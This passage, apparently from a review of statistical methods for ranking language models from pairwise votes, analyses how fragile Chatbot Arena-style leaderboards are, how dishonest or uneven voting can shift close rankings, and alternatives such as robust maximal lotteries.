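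The researchers also used 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The gain in tau was small, which they attribute to several kinds being almost equally popular.

### The methods compared

| Method | Dishonest behaviour covered | Records needed | Limit on dishonesty | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Raters reverse their honest preferences | Vote shares if ε is known, otherwise linked votes | Less than half of votes | 1,000 simulated items, with ε known |
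| CrowdBT and the model of Jin and colleagues | Each rater reverses preferences or guesses to a different degree | Votes labelled by rater | No proven limit, but the first fit must point the right way | 20 simulated items with a third of raters adversarial; two real datasets without planted adversaries |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Any change to a limited number of comparisons | Vote shares | A quarter of each response's comparisons in principle, under 1% for the algorithm | 50 simulated items; two real datasets with added false comparisons |
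| Datar and colleagues | Any votes, including coordinated ones | Votes labelled by rater, on pairs the operator assigns | Less than half of raters | 200 simulated items and a sushi survey, with thresholds outside the theorem |

For a developer who pays a fixed group of raters, CrowdBT or the model of Jin and colleagues is the most practical choice, because each rater casts many votes and the fit also gives less weight to careless raters, who are probably more common than saboteurs. A quick check of each rater's agreement with the majority would catch anyone who reverses every preference. Neither approach would reliably catch someone who lies only about a favourite, so each rater's votes are also worth checking separately for each response.

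### Public leaderboards

A public voting site has much less information about each rater. The Chatbot Arena figures given earlier average fewer than three votes per user, which is too few for any method to estimate a person's accuracy. The filter of Datar and colleagues is also poorly suited to such a site, because it requires each rater to compare one model with many assigned opponents.

A few dishonest votes can change the order of two closely ranked models. Suppose a model with 8,000 votes, about the site's average in January 2024, wins half of them against opponents of similar strength and trails the next model by 0.05 on the log-odds scale. About 200 extra votes in its favour would close the gap. That is 2.4% of the new total, in line with the threshold for close pairs. The number needed grows in proportion to the honest votes, so a model with 80,000 votes would need about 2,000. Moving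 a model past rivals with much larger leads takes a far larger share of the votes.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, which makes dishonest voting harder. With fifty models and random match-ups, a given model appears in only one match-up in 25, so someone who wants to help it has to recognise it when it appears. False votes by people who cannot recognise it are mostly noise. Anonymity therefore protects the ranking only to the extent that models' answers are hard to tell apart, and a developer probably knows its own model's style well.

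Chiang and colleagues test for abnormal voters by comparing the votes from each internet address with past votes. The test works best against implausible votes. A false win over a much stronger model raises the promoted model's score by up to twice as much as a false win over an equal, but it also stands out far more. A false vote in an even match doesn't stand out, because half of honest voters would cast the same vote.

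To detect bias in even matches, an operator needs a pattern over many votes from the same source. Ten votes in a row for the same model would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. On a site with tens of thousands of regular voters, a rule that flags such streaks would still flag dozens of honest people. A stricter rule needs more votes from each source. Testing one address at a time also gives no protection against a group whose members each cast a few votes.

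An operator can avoid this problem by checking the models' results instead of the voters. If a model does much better among anonymous visitors than among a small panel of trusted raters on the same kinds of prompts, the operator has reason to investigate, even if no single visitor looks suspicious. The gap doesn't prove fraud, because the two groups may honestly have different tastes. A small panel also cannot settle very close races, because it would need thousands of votes on the model in question to reliably detect a shift of 0.05 in log-odds.

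## Do real comparisons of language models fit the assumptions?

The completion and filtering methods assume that the scores are clearly separated, that pairs are missing at random, and that all honest raters share one underlying order. Public votes on language models fit none of these assumptions well, though the evidence against a shared order is weaker than it first appears.

### Two votes out of 57,477

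Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose deletion would change a leaderboard's top model. Nobody can try every small set of votes, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Choose two models and estimate, for every vote, how much deleting it would change the lead of one over the other.
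3. Delete the votes that support the lead most.
4. Refit the model and check whether the order has reversed.

They test the top k by applying these steps to pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest pair. The refit confirms every reversal they report. The method can still miss reversals, because several votes may matter together even though each looks unimportant alone.

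In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, deleting two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes recorded a loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to a much weaker model. (The paper's main results describe the opposite change of leader, but deleting a model's losses can only help it.) Deleting three votes changed the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten.

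The researchers ran the same test on other leaderboards and two sports. The last column below divides the number of deletions by the square root of the number of votes.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of total | Deletions ÷ √total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 0.05 |
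| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 0.04 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 0.18 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| MT-Bench | Model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 0.82 |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | 0.36 |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 1.59 |

### How close was the race?

A second experiment shows how small the lead on Chatbot Arena was. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials. The leader changed in 23 trials on the human Chatbot Arena votes and in none on any other dataset. Deleting 1% of the votes at random typically moves a lead by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that reverses 23% of the time is only about 7% of its standard error. On that evidence, the top model had about a 53% chance of really being better than the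 runner-up.

The two models were therefore tied for practical purposes, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown this. If each had about 3,000 votes, the lead was about 0.004 on the log-odds scale. Confirming a lead that small from direct comparisons alone would take about 700,000 votes. CURATRON's theorems are even less useful here, because their conditions become stricter as the smallest lead shrinks.

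The very small percentages in the table should be read with care, because even a solid lead can depend on a small share of a large dataset. If two models have 3,000 votes each and one leads by just enough to be statistically significant, deleting about 75 well-chosen votes, or 0.13% of the Chatbot Arena data, would reverse the lead. With 100 times as much data, reversing a lead that was just significant would require deleting about 750 votes, or 0.013%. The percentage falls because the number of deletions needed grows only with the square root of the size of the dataset.

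The last column of the table allows for this. By percentage, the tennis ranking looks almost nine times as robust as Search Arena, but in the last column the two are about equal. MT-Bench is near the top on both measures. Huang and colleagues suggest that its robustness comes from its expert raters and carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking may be wider.

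Missing votes affect how many deletions it takes to change the leader on Chatbot Arena. It took 38 further deletions after the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place.

### Is this evidence of dishonest voting?

The study does not show that anyone voted dishonestly. The two deleted votes were on a question about packaging Python code and a request for C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged that a typical user would have preferred the stronger model's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention.

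The voters whose votes are picked out may also have been sincere. The method would pick out surprising results even if every voter was honest and careful, because deleting an upset changes a score more than deleting an expected result does. Bradley–Terry predicts some upsets. A model that beats weak opponents 90% of the time should lose to them about 100 times in every 1,000 votes. An operator who deleted upsets as errors would make strong models look stronger than they are.

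The study does show that the top models were so close that a few false votes could have changed which one came first. A small chance difference in which honest visitors voted could also have changed it.

### How leaderboards and datasets choose pairs

Chatbot Arena favours close match-ups, which breaks the completion theorems' assumption that pairs are random. Developers also add and withdraw models, which makes the comparison counts more uneven and means that some models are never compared with each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found large differences between companies, and The Decoder reports that models from big providers received significantly more votes than those from smaller ones. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the study's accusations of favouritism.

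*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later release from the same site, in which the effect is visible. The release holds about 136,000 votes on 53 models, an average of 99 for each of the 1,378 possible pairs. The researchers still had to drop 30 models to get enough direct comparisons between the rest. An even spread of votes would have given the 253 pairs among the remaining 23 models about 25,000 votes, but they had at least 37,109, counting only prompts in four languages.

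Training datasets fit the assumption less well. When a dataset has two answers to each prompt and one judgment between them, there is no table of comparisons to complete. When it has several answers to each prompt, the developer chose which models or settings produced them and which answers to compare.

### What uneven sampling does to a ranking

If Bradley–Terry holds exactly and votes are plentiful, uneven sampling does not bias a maximum-likelihood ranking, but it makes some scores less certain than others. Uneven sampling is a bigger problem for general low-rank completion, because the scaling step in OptSpace is correct only if every cell was equally likely to be observed.

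When Bradley–Terry does not hold, the ranking can depend on how many votes each pair gets. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. With equal votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. With ten times as many votes on X–Y, it ranks X first, Z second and Y third. If the extra votes are on Y–Z instead, Y comes first. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would only make the operator more confident in the result.

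Selection also affects which models appear. Huang and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that large developers could test models privately and report only the best. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. For a model with 3,000 votes, the error is roughly 0.06 in log-odds, much more than the gap at the top of the 57,477-vote dataset. Votes collected after publication would gradually correct the error if the operator counted only those.

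### Ranges of positions

A leaderboard can avoid false precision by reporting a range of positions. Chatbot Arena's operators use the *bootstrap*, which draws a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores. Many repetitions give an interval for each model. The published position of model m is then

1 + (number of models whose interval lies entirely above m's interval).

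Models with overlapping intervals can share a position. Under this rule, the two GPT-4 versions would both have been first, because one led the other by only 7% of a standard error, so their intervals overlap almost completely.

The rule gives only the best position that the data allow, which favours models with few votes. Suppose a model is 0.25 behind a leader that has 10,000 votes. If the trailing model also has 10,000 votes, its interval lies well below the leader's and it cannot share first place. If it has only 300 votes, its interval is wide enough to overlap the leader's, so it shares first place. A fairer table would also give each model's worst plausible position, by counting the models whose intervals lie entirely below the model's own. The model with 300 votes would then have a wide range of positions instead of just first place.

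Requiring that two intervals not overlap is also a strict test of a difference. For two models with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference requires about 2.8. The joint error margins in *Low Rank for Rank* avoid this problem because they apply to the score gaps.

The bootstrap treats each vote as an independent draw from the people and prompts of interest. A person who votes twenty times does not supply twenty independent judgments, so the intervals are too narrow. Resampling users, each with all their votes, would account for repeated voting, but not for any difference between the site's visitors and the people who will use the models.

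Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on these intervals. Deleting 29 votes from the human Chatbot Arena data changed the set of models tied for first, as did deleting 25 from Search Arena. The intervals describe what happens when the sample varies at random, not when someone selects the most damaging votes, so these results don't mean the intervals failed. But they do mean that the edge of a tied group is as arbitrary as any other cut-off.

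### Cyclic preferences

The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles, but Khalaf and colleagues cite several earlier studies as evidence that preferences between language-model answers often contain them. Cycles can arise in at least three ways, and only some of them reflect what people want.

Differing tastes can produce a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Checking whether the matrix has rank near 2 cannot detect this cycle, because a three-by-three matrix whose entries are the negatives of their mirror images across the diagonal never has rank above 2.

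A model used as a rater can create cycles because the order of the answers affects its choices. If it cannot tell X, Y and Z apart and always chooses the first answer, it will produce a cycle whenever X is shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes this kind of cycle.

Sampling noise is the third source of cycles. If three models are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of votes, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Any leaderboard with many close models will therefore contain cycles, so a researcher has to show that a particular cycle is too strong to be due to chance.

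In the English-language votes in the study by Khalaf and colleagues, no model beats every other. The figures imply a cycle in which o4 Mini beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini beats DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek R1 beats o4 Mini. But Gemini appears to have won 56 of its 115 comparisons with o4 Mini, or 48.7%. If it had won two more of them, it would have beaten every other model, removing the cycle.

### The case against a single ranking

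In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Khalaf and colleagues argue that leaderboards should stop forcing varied judgments into one order. Part of their case is that the Bradley–Terry model can fail to rank a language model first even when it beats every other, and that adding near-copies of one language model can change the order of the rest.

One example shows both problems. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time, X beats Z 70% of the time, and Y beats Z 80% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by their average win rates, which are 65% for X, 60% for Y and 25% for Z. Now Z's developer releases two more versions that perform identically to Z. X's average rises to 67.5%, but Y's rises to 70%, because Y beats Z more often than X does. Y takes first place even though X still beats every other model more often than not.

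They recommend starting instead from a *maximal lottery*, an idea from voting theory. A lottery gives each model a probability of being picked. It is maximal if the model picked wins at least half the time on average against any rival. At least one maximal lottery always exists, even when there are cycles, and a standard linear program finds one quickly.

When one model beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. When three models form an evenly balanced cycle, each gets one third. Exact copies of a model share its probability and leave the other models' probabilities unchanged. The lottery produces a small top group instead of a full ranking.

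### Robust lotteries

Maximal lotteries have their own weakness, because a small change in who votes can greatly change the result. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of users. Within each group, users split 80 to 20 on every pair. Most English users prefer Model 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3. Most Spanish users agree on the first two pairs but prefer 3 to 1. If 51% of the votes come from English users, Model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability. If 49% do, the pooled votes form a cycle, and Models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each.

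A *robust lottery* protects against such shifts. The operator chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the total weight that may move from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the one whose worst result, across all permitted mixtures of groups and all rival models, is as good as possible. Setting ρ to 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery on the pooled votes, and setting it to 1 protects each group separately.

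With ρ at 1 in the example, the robust lottery picks Model 1 with probability two thirds and Model 2 with probability one third. The lottery wins at least 40% of the time in either group against any rival, whereas Model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time against Model 3 among Spanish users. Both groups clearly prefer Model 1 to Model 2, but the lottery includes Model 2 because it beats Model 3. A model's inclusion in the lottery is therefore not a recommendation to use that model by itself.

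### What the experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues divided the votes on their 23 models by prompt language. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The robust lottery with ρ at 1 gave Gemini a probability of 36.3%, DeepSeek R1 29.7%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27.4%, and Claude Opus 4 6.7%. The win rates below are for each lottery against the rival that does best against it.

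| Prompt language | Votes | Average votes per pair | Worst win rate, Gemini alone | Worst win rate, robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The robust lottery loses about 4 percentage points in English and Polish and gains 15 in Russian and 11 in Chinese. But with so few votes per pair, much of this could be noise. If a model were exactly as good as its 22 rivals and faced each of them 14 times, its worst recorded win rate would average about 28% by chance alone, after the researchers' small correction to low counts. Gemini's worst win rate in Russian is almost exactly the same.

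Mixing models also reduces the noise. If all 23 models were equally good and every group had the same taste, a lottery with these four probabilities would still have a worst win rate of about 38% in the Russian votes, ten points higher than a single model's.

The researchers also tested their lotteries on a fifth of the votes, which they had held back. As ρ increased, the results for the worst-off groups improved, and the gap between results on the held-back votes and the rest fell from about 6 percentage points to 2. A lottery can't do better on this test by fitting accidents in the data, but the test still favours mixtures because they average out noise. There are fewer than three held-back Russian votes per pair. It would be useful to repeat the analysis with the language labels shuffled at random. If the gains were just as large, they would have nothing to do with language.

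Their measure of disagreement has a similar problem. For each pair of models, it gives the probability that two randomly drawn votes come from languages whose majorities disagree, so it cannot exceed 50%. The five highest values among the 253 pairs run from 42% to 47%, and in four of the five, the English majority disagrees with the majorities in all three other languages. In the highest-scoring pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a reasoning version of Opus 4, the English majority favoured Opus, while the other three majorities favoured Gemini, based on a total of 32 votes. If two models were equally good, the English majority would disagree with all three others one time in eight, so 50 close pairs would produce about six examples by chance.

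The evidence from HUMAINE, a collection of votes with details about each rater, is somewhat stronger. Khalaf and colleagues used 15 of its models and compared four ethnic groups. The average pair of models had 136 votes from white raters, 39 from Black raters, 32 from Asian raters and 13 from raters of mixed ethnicity. On held-back votes, robust lotteries again improved the results for the worst-off groups and made them modestly worse for the best-off.

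The theory does not show how much of this is noise. Khalaf and colleagues derive a value of ρ that protects against errors in the estimated size of each group. That value is only about 0.025 for the four languages, but the theorem assumes that each group's preferences are known exactly. With 10 or 14 votes per pair, the main source of error is the estimate of those preferences.

Their general argument does not depend on these experiments. A pooled ranking weights each group by its share of the votes, and English has 71% here. An operator who publishes a single ranking has chosen that weighting, deliberately or not.

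### How a filter can remove honest minority judgments

In the earlier five-response example, a false entry reversed A's lead over E from +4 to −4. The same table could arise without anyone lying. Suppose one group of raters prefers E to A as strongly as everyone else prefers A to E, and that group happens to cast all the votes on the pair. They might be the only raters who read the prompt's language, or the only ones online when the site offered the pair. The same three triangles would fail, and any of the filters would treat the group's honest judgment like a lie.

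If a minority votes on every pair, its judgments are mixed with everyone else's, so a filter may remove nothing, but the ranking still follows the majority. How the operator assigns pairs therefore partly determines whether a minority's opinion is filtered out or outvoted.

Methods that model individual raters can disadvantage a minority more. Jin and colleagues' model reverses the votes of a rater who regularly disagrees with the common order. If that rater sincerely prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones, the model counts each vote for a short answer as support for a long one.

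### Can review or several rankings solve this?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest addressing this concern by having people review the comparisons that CURATRON flags before discarding them, and by fitting a mixture of several rankings when raters belong to groups with different tastes.

Review is practical when the filter flags only a few pairs, but a reviewer who shares the majority's taste will tend to conclude that the minority was wrong. Any reviewer also needs the original votes and some information about who cast them. Collecting new votes on the flagged pair from other members of the same group would be a better test. If they also prefer E to A, the first result was probably an honest difference in taste; otherwise, it was probably an error or an attack.

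Fitting several rankings addresses the problem more directly. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each group g makes up a share π_g of the raters and has its own scores, so that

P_ij = Σ π_g / (1 + e^−(θ_i^g − θ_j^g)).

Giving each of two groups of raters its own scores for fifteen responses takes 29 numbers instead of 14, and the average preferences may not be enough to estimate them. If the groups are equally large and have exactly opposite scores, every entry in the pooled table is 0.5, as it would be if all the responses were equally good. Linking votes to individual raters would make it possible to tell these cases apart. For example, if one group ranks A above B above C and the other ranks them in reverse, a person who prefers A to B would also tend to prefer B to C. Such patterns are hard to detect on a public site where most visitors vote only a few times.

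A mixture also cannot simply be added to CURATRON. The log-odds of an average of two Bradley–Terry tables generally do not form a rank-2 matrix, so robust PCA set to rank 2 may discard honest entries before anyone looks for groups. Researchers would have to separate the groups first and then filter each one, with fewer votes for each table.

The mixture model also would not identify dishonest raters. A coordinated group that always promotes one answer would appear as another group with its own ranking, and the operator would need evidence beyond the votes to decide whether to count its votes.
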